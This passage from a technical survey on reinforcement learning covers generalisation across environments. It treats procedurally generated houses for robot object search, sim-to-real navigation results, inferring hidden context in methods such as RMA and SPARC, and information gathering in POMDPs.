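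|J_q(π) − J_p(π)| ≤ V_max · TV(p, q), where TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_c |p(c) − q(c)|.

TV is the *total variation distance*, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn p into q. The difference is the sum over contexts c of (q(c) − p(c)) · V(π, c). Contexts that are more likely under q gain a total probability of TV, so they add at most V_max · TV to this sum. Contexts that are less likely under q cannot add to it, because no return is negative. The difference is therefore at most V_max · TV, and swapping p and q gives the same bound in the other direction.

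In the beacon problem, success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so V_max is 1. A mix with 95% A and an equal mix are 0.45 apart. When the mix changes from the first to the second, the success rate of going left on a strong reading drops from 77% to 50%, a loss of 27 points, within the bound of 45. The bound can also be useful for houses. If 10% of the homes in a city have stairs and no training house does, but the city homes and training houses are otherwise alike, stairs can lower the success rate by at most ten points.

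If p and q have no context in common, the distance is 1 and the bound is V_max. This bound is uninformative, because a return between 0 and V_max can never change by more than V_max. This happens when policies are trained only in A and tested only in B. The bound is then the same for the policy that goes left on a strong reading, which loses 60 points, and the policy that relies on the calibration signal, which loses none.

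If a context is an exact house, a new generated house almost never matches one of the 10,000 in training, so the total variation distance is practically 1 even when the same program generated them all. A policy can succeed in the new house only because of what that house shares with the training houses, and the total variation distance does not measure how similar two different houses are.

### Success in unseen houses

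Deitke and colleagues trained the same network on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 houses, each time until it found the target in 80% of training searches. They then tested it without retraining in four other collections of simulated homes. AI2-iTHOR contains single rooms, RoboTHOR contains apartments built from wall panels, ArchitecTHOR contains large houses designed by artists, and HM3D contains scans of real homes.

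| Training houses | AI2-iTHOR | RoboTHOR | ArchitecTHOR | HM3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.7% | 8.5% | 11.3% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 18.6% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | 33.1% | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 64.9% | 44.5% | 27.0% | 9.7% |

All four networks did equally well in training, so their training scores did not predict these differences. In AI2-iTHOR and RoboTHOR, the success rate rose by about 12 points with every tenfold increase in the number of training houses. At that rate, the next 12 points would require 100,000 houses.

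In the scanned homes, agents trained on 10,000 generated houses did no better than agents trained on 100. Adding houses from the same generator covers its distribution more densely but does not bring that distribution closer to real homes. Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*, found that agents trained in 122 scenes designed by people succeeded in 19.2% of searches in scanned homes, while agents trained on about a hundred times as many ProcTHOR houses succeeded in 12.5%. They conclude that adding scenes soon stops helping and that realism then becomes the bottleneck.

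More houses usually also means more varied experience in general, so Ehsani and colleagues separated the two. They trained one agent on 1,000 searches in each of 100 houses and another on ten searches in each of 10,000 houses, so each had 100,000 training searches. In new generated houses, the first agent succeeded 43.5% of the time and the second 57.0%. Both visited about half of the rooms, so more exploration alone does not explain the second agent's higher success rate.

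The network matters as much as the houses. Zeng and colleagues kept the original 10,000 houses but replaced the image encoder and memory of the earlier ProcTHOR policy with larger transformer networks, and success in new generated houses rose from 67.7% to 82.4%. With 150,000 houses and a different robot, their policy found the target in 85.5% of 200 searches, each in a different unseen house. It averaged 82.5% over 16 repetitions of this test. Ehsani and colleagues' approach averaged 56.7% on the same test, even after Zeng and colleagues retrained it on 2.3 million demonstrations instead of 100,000.

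### Compromising between contexts or inferring them

Randomisation can force a policy without memory to compromise. Suppose training includes two camera lenses, and the robot has to stop within a metre of a mug. At one metre, the mug fills 5% of the image's width with the wide lens and 10% with the narrow one. If the policy stops at 5%, it is correct with the wide lens but still two metres away with the narrow one. To be within a metre with either lens, it has to stop at 10%, which means driving to within half a metre with the wide lens. If the mug is at the back of a deep counter, a robot with the wide lens can't get that close and never stops.

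A policy with memory can infer which lens the robot has. When the mug first fills 2.5% of the image, it is either two metres away through the wide lens or four metres away through the narrow one. After the robot drives one metre towards it, the mug fills 5% of the image in the first case and 3.3% in the second. The policy can use this difference to stop at the right distance with either lens. Designers explicitly train the context encoders in the next section to estimate the context, but a memory policy can learn to estimate the lens without that separate objective, because doing so earns more reward across the training contexts.

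Memory helps agents search generated houses, but it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from inferring the hidden context. Ehsani and colleagues trained agents on stretches of 10, 50 or 100 steps, and the agents succeeded in 34%, 40.5% and 55% of searches respectively. An agent that remembers more steps also knows better which rooms it has already searched, which would help even if it knew everything about the home's appearance.

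OpenAI found more direct evidence in 2019 with a robot hand it had trained in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. When the researchers erased the policy's recurrent memory partway through a simulated trial, the hand slowed down and then sped up again, as one would expect if it was re-estimating properties such as the cube's size or friction. Training used *automatic domain randomisation*, which started with a single simulated environment and widened the range of a property whenever the policy did well at the edge of the current range.

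### From generated houses to real robots

Zeng and colleagues tested their policies on two real robots, a small LoCoBot and a taller Stretch, in homes that neither robot had entered before. The policies had no real-world training, and they received colour images and the target's name but no map or depth images. The table compares them with earlier policies on the same or similar sets of searches.

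| Policy | Robot | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR | LoCoBot | 4 of 15 |
| Phone2Proc | LoCoBot | 10 of 15 |
| PoliFormer | LoCoBot | 12 of 15 |
| SPOC | Stretch | 9 of 18 |
| SPOC with an object detector | Stretch | 15 of 18 |
| PoliFormer | Stretch | 15 of 18 |
| PoliFormer with an object detector | Stretch | 16 of 18 |

PoliFormer found most of its targets, although it is an end-to-end policy like the one that failed to transfer to the homes in Gervet and colleagues' study. The comparison is not exact, because the Stretch benchmark counts a target as found within two metres and allows 600 steps, while Gervet and colleagues allowed one metre and 200 steps.

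PoliFormer's success must depend on more than house variety. The ProcTHOR policy and the LoCoBot version of PoliFormer trained on the same 10,000 houses, but the ProcTHOR policy found four targets and PoliFormer found twelve. PoliFormer processes its images with DINOv2, and Zeng and colleagues stress the importance of leaving this vision model unchanged while the rest of the policy trains in simulation. DINOv2 had already learned from a huge number of ordinary photographs, so the policy did not have to learn visual features from rendered images. DINOv2 alone is not enough, since Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues' policy also used its features but transferred poorly after training in a single simulated studio.

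Recognising the target was the main difficulty for SPOC. In simulation, giving the agent the target's position in the image whenever the target was visible raised success from 55% to 85%. On the real robot, a ready-made object detector had a similar effect. The agent seems to have learned to explore homes better than it learned to recognise objects from training in generated houses.

The 95% confidence interval for 15 successes in 18 searches is 61% to 94%. Even this is optimistic for new homes, because each robot started from only three positions and so searched at most three homes. PoliFormer's policy also has a weakness that might not show up in a small home. After more than four rooms, its memory of where it has been begins to fail, and it returns to rooms it has already searched. In simulation, it found 89% of targets one to three metres away and 72% of those more than ten metres away.

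### What to vary, and by how much

Wider ranges make it more likely that training covers the real home, but they also add contexts that the robot will never meet, which can make the policy too cautious. In the lens example, if every real robot has the wide lens, driving to within half a metre is wasted effort that the policy learned only because the designer included a narrow lens. Memory lets the robot avoid much of this extra driving, but only if it can identify the lens before it has to act.

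Training also takes a long time. Zeng and colleagues trained the Stretch policy for four and a half days on 32 GPUs. The LoCoBot policy took 435 million steps, which a real robot would need about 70 years to collect at the pace Truong and colleagues estimated. The policy probably learns little from many of those steps, because it already handles most of the houses or has no chance of succeeding in them.

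In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) present WEDGE, a method that chooses houses to suit the policy. WEDGE compares successful and failed searches, and a language model proposes measurable reasons for the difference, such as how much of the route the robot must travel before the target comes into view. WEDGE tests each proposal on all the recorded searches, picks the one with the largest effect on success and generates new searches with that difficulty. It then runs the policy five times on each new search and keeps the searches in which the policy succeeds two or three times.

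This filter keeps 62.5% of the searches that the policy would complete half of the time, but only 8% of those that it would complete 90% or 10% of the time. Its drawback is that the program has to run five trial searches for each candidate. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on three different agents. Further training on the selected searches consistently helped the agents more than the same amount of training on random or merely difficult ones. For two of the agents, the improvement carried over from generated houses to scanned homes.

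Choosing the ranges is harder, because the designer has to decide what a plausible home looks like. In *SceneBloom*, Liu, Qin and Wan (2026) tested how much furniture arrangement matters. Their generator uses an image model to propose an arrangement, then a geometric program to turn it into a room without overlapping objects. They trained the exploration part of a map-based policy in 40, 80 or 120 generated houses and tested it in 36 scanned homes. Success rose from 29.7% without training to 35.3% on average. Training on an equal number of scanned homes raised success by only about 3.3 points, although those scans came from the same collection as the test homes.

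When Liu and colleagues placed the same furniture at random in the same rooms, most of the advantage over real scans disappeared. Randomly placed furniture often blocked part of the floor, which confined the training searches to part of the house. The added variety was harmful because it removed the regularities that a searching robot needs.

They also made some rooms harder by adding tall wardrobes that could hide the target. After further training in these rooms, another policy succeeded in 49.5% of searches in scanned homes, compared with 48.6% after training without the wardrobes. The difference is about eight searches out of 864, so it may be due to chance.

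A drone that searches indoors needs to train in houses with several rooms, because in a single room it can often find the target by flying up and looking around. Varying only the room's appearance would not teach it to look behind a door. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) therefore trained *AION*'s exploration policy in more than 10,000 multi-room ProcTHOR houses.

Automatic domain randomisation can adjust the range of a property only if the designer included that property. For example, it can widen the range of ceiling heights, but it cannot add staircases if the designer left them out. It also measures progress by the policy's success in simulation, which does not show whether the new contexts resemble the real ones.

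### Three reconstructed places

If engineers know where a robot will work, they can reconstruct that place and train there. The training distribution then includes something very close to the test context, which nearly provides the overlap that the total variation bound requires. Phone2Proc, in the table of real searches, scans the robot's future home and continues training in many simulated variations of it. On the LoCoBot, PoliFormer found two more targets in 15 searches than Phone2Proc did, without such a scan. That difference is too small to show that generic training is better, and the two policies also used different networks.

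In *ReaDy-Go*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2026) built realistic virtual copies of an outdoor area, a lobby and a library. They filmed each one for about six minutes and used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured shapes and can show it from new viewpoints. They added moving people and trained a small network to imitate a planner that knew the whole scene. The robot's task was easier than object search because it knew where its goal was relative to itself. It had to get within a metre of the goal in 50 seconds without a collision.

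Policies trained for a single place did very well when a real robot used them there. Yoo and colleagues then trained one policy on all three places and tested it in a new, fourth place. For comparison, they ran ViNT in the first three places. ViNT is a general navigation model trained on a large collection of real robot data, but not on the reconstructions of those places.

| Policy | Test place | Success without moving people | Success with moving people |
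|---|---|---|---|
| One policy per place | The place it trained for | 97% | 80% |
| One policy for all three | A fourth place | 70% | 50% |
| ViNT | The first three places | 63% | 30% |

The first and last rows show averages over three places, with ten trials per place in each condition. The middle row has only ten trials per condition, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 40% to 89% without people moving around and from 24% to 76% with them. The fourth place may also have been easier or harder than the others. Still, three short videos were enough to train a policy that often reached its goal in a new place, and its results there roughly match those of a general model with 15 times as many parameters.

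The policy was slower in the fourth environment, averaging 30.6 seconds when no moving people were present, compared with 11 to 19 seconds for the specialised policies. Much of this difference arises because Yoo and colleagues count each failure as the full 50 seconds. The seven successful runs took about 22 seconds on average.

They did not vary the number of reconstructed places or use the fourth one to test a policy trained on generated houses, so it is unknown whether another six-minute video would help more than another thousand generated houses. The answer probably depends on the task. Avoiding people and furniture on the way to a known point takes much the same skill in a lobby as in a library, but three places contain very few examples of where people keep their mugs.

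## Driving unseen cars by inferring their properties from recent motion

A policy with memory can learn on its own to tell two camera lenses apart, but designers can also train a network specifically to infer the context. Bram Grooten and colleagues at Sony AI did this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, where a single policy drives about 100 unfamiliar vehicles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

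Driving a lap is a control task rather than a search, because the driver has nothing to find. The hidden context is the car's properties, such as its mass, engine type and wheel size, and it mainly changes what the actions do, whereas in most of the searches so far it changed what the observations meant. The training method carries over to search, since the true wind or terrain is available in a simulator just as a car's mass is available in the game. But a driver gets information about the car's mass whenever the car accelerates or brakes, while an odour searcher may smell nothing for many steps.

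### Recovering a summary of the context

SPARC builds on an earlier method called Rapid Motor Adaptation. In *RMA* (2021), Kumar, Fu and colleagues used it to train a four-legged robot in two phases, both in simulation.

1. An encoder ψ receives the true context c, which is privileged information. Here c is 17 numbers, including the robot's payload, the strength of its motors and the friction of the ground. The encoder compresses them into a summary of eight numbers, z = ψ(c), and a policy chooses actions from the robot's current state and z. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so the summary keeps what matters for walking.
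2. A second encoder φ learns to recover the same summary from the history h, the robot's last 50 states and actions. These cover half a second. Training minimises the squared error ‖φ(h) − ψ(c)‖², which the program can calculate because the simulator knows c.

On the real robot, φ(h) takes the place of ψ(c), and the policy stays the same.

In the second phase, the simulated robot walks using φ's own estimates, which are poor at first. If it walked using the true summary, φ would learn only from examples of good walking and might estimate poorly when the robot stumbled.

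A simplified car shows what the two encoders have to learn. Suppose its acceleration is u · F/m, where u is the throttle setting from 0 to 1, F is the engine's maximum force and m is the car's mass. In training, ψ receives a force of 6,000 newtons and a mass of 1,500 kilograms, and could summarise them as F/m = 4. These values are hidden in the test, but if the car has just accelerated at 2 m/s² on half throttle, φ can work out that F/m is 2 / 0.5 = 4. To accelerate at 3 m/s², the policy then sets the throttle to 3/4.

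A car with twice the force and twice the mass would produce the same history and need the same throttle, so the encoder cannot distinguish the two cars and doesn't need to. Kumar and colleagues give this as one reason for estimating a summary rather than the physical parameters. Their simulated tests, which used slightly wider ranges of conditions than training, support the choice.

| Method | Success rate |
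|---|---|
| Policy given the true summary | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation, no summary | 62.4% |
| Policy with estimates of the physical parameters | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation without the second encoder | 52.1% |

In these tests, the context changed during the episode, about once every 100 steps. The second encoder could follow the changes because it used only the last half-second.

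### Training both encoders at once

SPARC, short for "single-phase adaptation for robust control", merges the two phases. It trains an *expert* policy that receives the true context and an *adapter* policy that receives only the history and the current observation. Only the adapter is used at test time. Each update improves the expert and its encoder ψ by reinforcement learning, moves φ(h) closer to ψ(c) by supervised learning, and copies the expert's remaining layers into the adapter.

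The target ψ(c) therefore keeps changing while φ learns to match it, but the designers do not have to choose one version of the expert to freeze. Grooten and colleagues think having to choose is a weakness of the two-phase method, because an encoder trained against a single version can fit some contexts much better than others.

The adapter also drives during training, so φ learns from situations caused by its own mistakes. When the expert drove instead, the share of unseen cars that completed a lap of the Nürburgring, the longest track, fell from 89% to 85%, but the share stayed the same on the other two tracks.

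### Results with about 100 unseen cars

Grooten and colleagues ranked the game's roughly 500 cars by how unusual their features were and kept the most unusual fifth for testing. These include a tiny racing kart, a very fast Dodge concept car and a heavy Toyota pickup truck. Every method trained on the other 400 or so. The table shows the percentage of unseen cars that completed a lap, averaged over three training runs.

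| Policy | Input in the test | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | Current observation | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| History | Observation and history | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | Observation and history | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
| SPARC | Observation and history | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Oracle | Observation and true context | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

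Averaged over the three tracks, SPARC completed a lap with 95.7% of the cars and the observation-only policy with 92.3%. Evidently, most of these cars can be driven around a lap without inferring their properties, even though Grooten and colleagues chose them because they were unusual. Rapid Motor Adaptation did badly on the Nürburgring, but it also failed with 12% of the cars it had trained on there, so poor generalisation explains only part of the result.

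They also divided each policy's lap times by those of the game's built-in driver, counting a car that never completed a lap as 2. On Grand Valley, SPARC averaged 1.049 and the observation-only policy 1.064. Without the failures, the averages are about 1.03 and 1.02, so SPARC's better score comes from completing a lap in more cars, not from driving faster. This second comparison is slightly unfair to SPARC because its average includes difficult cars in which only SPARC completed a lap.

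The methods differed more after the game's developers changed its physics in March 2025. Grooten and colleagues tested the old policies on Grand Valley without retraining them. With unseen cars, SPARC's completion rate fell from 98% to 97%, Rapid Motor Adaptation's from 95% to 82%, the history policy's from 94% to 73% and the observation-only policy's from 93% to 75%. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of cars, so the results probably come from a single training run per method.

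A policy can be robust to new physics without inferring it. The oracle's completion rate fell only slightly after the update, from 93% to 91%, even though the oracle had no history from which to infer the change and its context described the car but not the update. SPARC's own small drop therefore does not show that it inferred the new physics.

### When the true context did not help

The oracle was the fastest policy on all three tracks with the cars it had trained on, but with unseen cars it had the lowest completion rate on two of them. In a separate test that varied one car's power and mass, it was again slightly worse than SPARC outside the training range.

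One explanation, which Grooten and colleagues give for the power and mass test, is that the history contains useful information the oracle lacks. Another is that the oracle receives the car's features as raw numbers. A mass far below any in training is an unfamiliar input, and a neural network may respond to it unpredictably. The same car's history, however, may closely resemble that of a training car that accelerates and turns similarly. Testing an oracle that also receives the history would help separate the two explanations.

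The true context did help in some tasks. Grooten and colleagues trained three simulated walking and running robots in wind, then tested them across a range of wind speeds twice as wide. The oracle scored higher than SPARC with the one-legged hopper (1,710 to 1,348), but lower with the cheetah (7,821 to 10,018).

### Learning the context by predicting what comes next

Both encoders described so far need a simulator that provides the true context. A world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, can learn about the context without being given it. For example, gravity affects how a ball falls, so a model that predicts the fall well has to represent gravity in some form.

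Dreamer, a well-known method of this kind, learns a world model with a recurrent state, then trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) compared a Dreamer that had to infer the context with their own "contextual" version, which received the true context in every part of the model. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert trained for the context gets 1.

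In one task, the agent balanced a pole on a cart using camera images. Within the training range of pole lengths, both versions scored 1. Outside that range, the contextual version scored 0.37 and the ordinary one 0.17. In a walking task with varying gravity and motor strength, the ordinary version did better outside the training ranges when the agent received numerical readings instead of images, scoring 0.76 against 0.68 for the contextual one.

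Röder and colleagues added a separate context encoder to Dreamer in a method called DALI. The encoder turns recent observations and actions into a summary z, and a small network f uses this summary to predict the next observation. Training minimises the average of

‖o_next − f(o, a, z)‖²

where o is the current observation, a is the action and o_next is the observation that follows. Dreamer's recurrent state has to store the agent's situation as well as the context. A separate encoder leaves more room for both.

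In the hardest test of DALI, the agent had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Gravity ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal in training and from 0.1 to 2 times normal in the test. String length also varied beyond its training range. With numerical readings, DALI scored 0.37, ordinary Dreamer about 0.20, and two versions given the true context 0.23 and 0.28. With images, DALI scored 96% higher than ordinary Dreamer, but both scores were low, at 0.27 and 0.14. All the methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95 within the training range, so even the best method lost most of its performance outside that range. In the walking task, where the test was closer to training, DALI's advantage over ordinary Dreamer was 4%.

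Röder and colleagues also prove that a short window can contain nearly all the available information about the context. The required length is proportional to log(1/δ)/λ, where δ is the fraction of information lost and λ measures how quickly observations become independent of earlier ones. For typical simulated robots, they estimate a length of about 64 steps. The theorem assumes that the dynamics vary smoothly with the context and that the agent explores enough to make different contexts distinguishable, and it does not guarantee that the policy will use the information well.

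### Contexts that demand opposite actions

A heavy car and a light one need different amounts of braking, but a compromise between them often works. No compromise is possible if the same command has opposite effects in two contexts, as when a motor is wired backwards. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) studies this case.

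They call a set of contexts *non-overlapping* if every policy that uses only the current state must do noticeably worse than the best policy in at least one context. Formally, there has to be some ε > 0 such that every state-only policy π satisfies

max over c of [V(π*_c, c) − V(π, c)] ≥ ε

where V is the expected return, rescaled to make tasks comparable, and π*_c is the best policy for context c. The difference in brackets is the policy's regret in that context.

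Suppose a cart at position 0 has to reach position 1 in a single move. The "right" button moves it right in context A and left in context B. A policy that presses "right" with probability p succeeds with probability p in A and 1 − p in B. These add up to 1, so the policy succeeds at most half the time in one of the contexts. An agent that knew the context would always succeed, so ε is 0.5.

Benad and colleagues prove a more general version. Reversing the motor has the same effect as replacing a policy with its mirror image, which takes the opposite of every action. If, for every policy, the returns of the policy and its mirror image in the normal context add up to at most 2Δ, no state-only policy can average more than Δ over the two contexts. This condition means that a policy and its mirror image cannot both do well, which is usually true when the agent has to reach a particular place.

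The result does not cover policies with memory, which may be able to infer the context after one try, as in Biedenkapp's toy example. Suppose the cart can make several moves, and pressing "right" takes it to −1. An agent with memory can then press "left" twice and reach position 1 after three moves. A state-only policy could also learn to press "left" at −1, but this takes the cart back to 0, where the policy presses "right" again and returns to −1. Choosing at random would eventually break the loop but would waste moves.

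Benad and colleagues' own method, DMA*-SH, infers the context with an encoder much like DALI's, which learns to predict how the state will change. It feeds the encoder's summary of the context to a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs weights for other networks. These weights are for a small module in the prediction model, the policy and the network that estimates the value of actions. A change in the summary can therefore reverse the policy's response to a state. The next table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over training and test contexts.

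| Agent | Receives the true context | Overlapping contexts | Non-overlapping contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, no memory | No | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Amago, a general agent with memory | No | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Context added to the policy's input | Yes | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Context through a hypernetwork | Yes | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DMA*-SH | No | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Inferring the context helps little when contexts overlap, as with most of the cars. When they don't overlap, DMA*-SH scores almost twice as high as domain randomisation without memory. Amago achieves about four-fifths of that improvement without any special encoder, although it is also a larger network and uses a different learning algorithm.

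To explain why the hypernetwork helps, Benad and colleagues prove that an ordinary network with the state s and the summary z as inputs cannot represent the product s · z exactly over a continuous range. Such a network is built from linear pieces, and the product is curved. With only two contexts, however, the restriction disappears. If z is 1 or −1 and s lies between −1 and 1, then

s · z = (|s + z| − |s − z|) / 2

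and an ordinary network can compute the right-hand side exactly. The theorem therefore does not show that ordinary networks must fail when a motor is reversed. The stronger evidence is that adding the hypernetwork raised the score on non-overlapping contexts from 0.75 to 0.80.

DMA*-SH achieved better results than two simpler versions, although its learned summary contained less information about the full context. In one task, the summary clearly separated normal from reversed motors but largely left out differences in mass, which hardly affected the right action. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that a policy does not need the exact physical parameters.

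### When the history does not identify the context

An encoder trained with squared error does poorly when two contexts look alike but need different actions. Suppose the correct summary is 1 in context A and −1 in context B, and the history fits both equally well. The estimate with the smallest expected error is their average, 0, which describes neither context. If the evidence favours B by 90% to 10%, the estimate is −0.8. This has the same sign as B's summary, but a policy trained only on 1 and −1 may still respond badly to it. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) addresses this problem by continuing to train the policy on the encoder's imperfect estimates.

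Averaging would be even more damaging if a designer included the target's location in the context. If an odour source is equally likely to be 100 metres east or west of the searcher, the average is the searcher's own position. It would be safer to let the encoder estimate the wind and to keep a full probability distribution over the source's location.

Inference can also fail when the test context is outside the encoder's training range, though some tests are less far outside that range than they appear. In Grooten and colleagues' single-car test, power and mass each varied from 75% to 125% of normal in training and from 50% to 150% in the test. Of the 320 test settings outside the training range, 194 have a power-to-mass ratio that also occurred in training. The policies performed worst with light, powerful cars, whose ratio reaches 3, compared with at most 1.67 in training.

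Finally, the history may be far too short for a search. SPARC starts each episode with a history of zeros, so it has no information about the car until it has driven for a few moments. Grooten and colleagues found that 50 steps worked best in the wind tests, and that longer histories did not help. In the earlier odour example, the chance of a detection 45 steps downwind of the source was 3.0% per step in one wind and 1.8% in a more turbulent one. A searcher that spent 50 steps at that distance would average 1.5 detections in the first wind and 0.9 in the second, which is too little evidence for any encoder to tell the two winds apart reliably.

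The searcher might learn more by moving to a place where the two winds produce clearly different readings. SPARC does little to encourage this, because the adapter copies its decision layers from an expert that is given the context and never has to find it out.

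## Acting to find out which environment one is in

SPARC's adapter learns about a car only from what ordinary driving reveals. An agent can also choose actions to reveal the context. Shi and colleagues train agents to do this with contextual information-directed sampling (C-IDS), which adds the value of information to the expected return. Infotaxis, by contrast, selects actions only for the information they provide.

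### A light side and a dark side

Platt, Tedrake and colleagues introduced the light-dark task in *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations* (2010), and researchers still use it as a benchmark, for example in *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026). In the usual version, the agent's position sensor is more accurate near a light, so the agent may have to move away from its goal, towards the light, to find out where it is.

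In Shi and colleagues' version, the agent has 20 steps on a line. At each step it moves about one unit left or right, or stays still and reads its position. The error of a reading has a variance of 1 on the light side and 8 on the dark side. The hidden context determines which side is light. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the reward region, which is on the light side, and −1 for each step elsewhere. It does not see these rewards until the episode ends, so it has to infer the context from its readings.

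The agent starts close to the boundary, where a reading reveals almost nothing about the context, because even if the agent could tell that it was in the light, it would not know which side it was on. One step to the right puts it on the right-hand side with 99% probability, and the size of the error in a reading then helps identify the context. A reading at the agent's expected position favours "light on the right" by 2.8 to 1, and a reading three units away favours "dark on the right" by 18 to 1.

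### What a sensing step is worth

Suppose, to simplify, that the agent always knows its exact position and that the reward region starts two steps from the boundary. The agent walks two steps right, takes a fixed number of readings, and then stays or walks to the other side, depending on which context is more likely given the readings.

| Readings | Right choice if the right side pays | Right choice if the left side pays | Average return |
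|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | −1.0 |
| 1 | 88% | 59% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 91% | 74% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 93% | 83% | 7.9 |
| 4 | 95% | 88% | 8.0 |
| 5 | 96% | 91% | 7.7 |

The first reading raises the average return by about six points. If the right side gives reward, reading doesn't lower the return, because the agent is already collecting reward. If the left side gives reward, each reading delays the agent's arrival there and lowers the return by two points. After four readings, the loss from this delay outweighs the gain in accuracy. An agent that decided after each reading whether to take another could do somewhat better. But even if a single reading always revealed the context, the average return could not exceed 14, because the agent has to leave the boundary first and may go the wrong way.

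This calculation uses only expected return, with no bonus for information. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that there is no distinction in a POMDP between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. An optimal policy accounts for both effects of every action.

The beacon problem shows why this works. If p is the probability of context A, the best policy with one reading of the detector succeeds with probability

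V(p) = max(0.2 + 0.6p, 0.8 − 0.6p).

The graph is V-shaped, with its lowest point at p = 0.5, where V is 0.5. The calibration signal moves p from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9, and V is 0.74 at both. In general, the value function of a POMDP is *convex*, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, use this to show that

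average of V over the updated beliefs ≥ V at the average belief.

Free information therefore never lowers the value of an optimal policy. It adds no value if all the updated beliefs lie on the same straight piece of the graph. The calibration signal was worthless when p was 0.95 because it moved p to either 0.68 or 0.99, which are both on the right-hand arm of the V.

### Adding a bonus for information

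C-IDS looks for the policy π that maximises

V̄(π) + τ · I(C; Y), where I(C; Y) = H(C) − H(C | Y).

V̄ is the expected return, averaged over the agent's current belief about the context C. Y is the sequence of observations and actions in an episode. The *mutual information* I(C; Y) is the average amount by which Y reduces the entropy of that belief. The weight τ sets how much return the agent may give up for each unit of information.

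Such a bonus can reward useless information. When A has a probability of 95%, the calibration signal cannot improve the agent's choice but still carries 0.12 bits about the context. The agent would therefore accept a loss of up to 0.12τ to get it.

A bonus for information gain can help because most solvers are approximate. Early in training, an agent that has not learned how to use a reading gains nothing by taking one, so it may stop taking readings before it learns to use them. A bonus keeps it taking them. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) reports that a planner with such a bonus found better solutions to a two-dimensional light-dark task, and found them much faster.

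The choice of bonus matters. Laouar and colleagues tested a planner that favours actions with high *observation entropy*, meaning that the resulting observations are hard to predict. Such observations can be unrelated to the reward, and the planner came last among the methods they compared on all three benchmarks.

### How C-IDS trains its policy

The policy is a recurrent network that turns the history of readings into an action. Shi and colleagues train it with a *variational policy gradient*, which starts by defining a target distribution over trajectories y and contexts c:

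Q(y, c) ∝ P(c | y) · exp(R_c(y) / τ)

Here R_c(y) is the expected return of trajectory y in context c. The target gives more weight to trajectories that earn a high return and that identify the context. Training then brings the policy's own distribution, P_θ(y, c), closer to the target by reducing the average of log(P_θ / Q). Since P_θ(y, c) equals P_θ(y) · P(c | y), the factor P(c | y) cancels, and the loss is

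L(θ) = average of [log P_θ(y) − R_c(y) / τ] + a constant.

In each round, the program simulates 200 trajectories and calculates the bracket for each. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make trajectories with a low value more likely, meaning those that earn a high reward or that the policy rarely produces. Calculating P_θ(y) requires a model of the readings in both contexts, so the designer has to know both in advance, although the finished policy needs only its history.

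However, P(c | y) was the only factor in the target that measured how well a trajectory identifies the context. Without it, reducing the loss amounts to maximising

expected return + τ · H(Y),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the whole trajectory. This entropy equals I(C; Y) + H(Y | C), so it includes the mutual information but also all the randomness within each context. With Shi and colleagues' τ of 0.2 and natural logarithms, every reading adds at least 0.28 to this objective on the light side and 0.49 on the dark side, even if the agent already knows the context. The formula therefore rewards sensing, and it rewards noisy readings most. That may well help training, but it resembles the observation-entropy bonus more than the objective Shi and colleagues set out to maximise.

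### Results on the light-dark task

Shi and colleagues compared C-IDS with two solvers that treat the context as part of the hidden state. POMCP chooses each action by simulating many possible futures, and RDPG trains a recurrent policy. The table shows averages over 200 test trajectories, with the reported margins.

| Method | Total return | Remaining context entropy |
|---|---|---|
| C-IDS | 10.57 ± 1.35 | 0.02 |
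| Recurrent policy | −3.57 ± 3.05 | 0.16 |
| POMCP | −6.50 ± 2.02 | 1.00 |

The C-IDS agent first goes right in both contexts and takes readings. If the readings vary a lot, it turns round and goes left. An entropy of 1 bit means that the agent has learned nothing about which of the two contexts it is in. When Shi and colleagues increased the difference in noise between the two sides, the remaining entropy fell and the return rose.

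POMCP always went right and the recurrent policy always went left. In the simplified version of the task, blindly picking a side and staying there earns −1 on average. The recurrent policy's score is within its margin of error of that average and POMCP's is worse, so neither is a demanding baseline.

The recurrent policy's trajectories also leave surprisingly little entropy about the context, at 0.16 bits. An observer who inferred the context from them would be wrong at most 8% of the time. The policy apparently collected the evidence but failed to act on it.

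An exact solution of the POMDP with the context added to the state would, by definition, have the highest possible average return, so C-IDS could match it but not beat it. *Information Particle Filter Tree* (2020), which Shi and colleagues cite for the light-dark task, makes the same point when it describes POMDP planning as inherently gathering the information needed to act optimally. The advantage of 14 to 17 points is therefore over two approximate solvers, and it does not show that the POMDP formulation is at fault.

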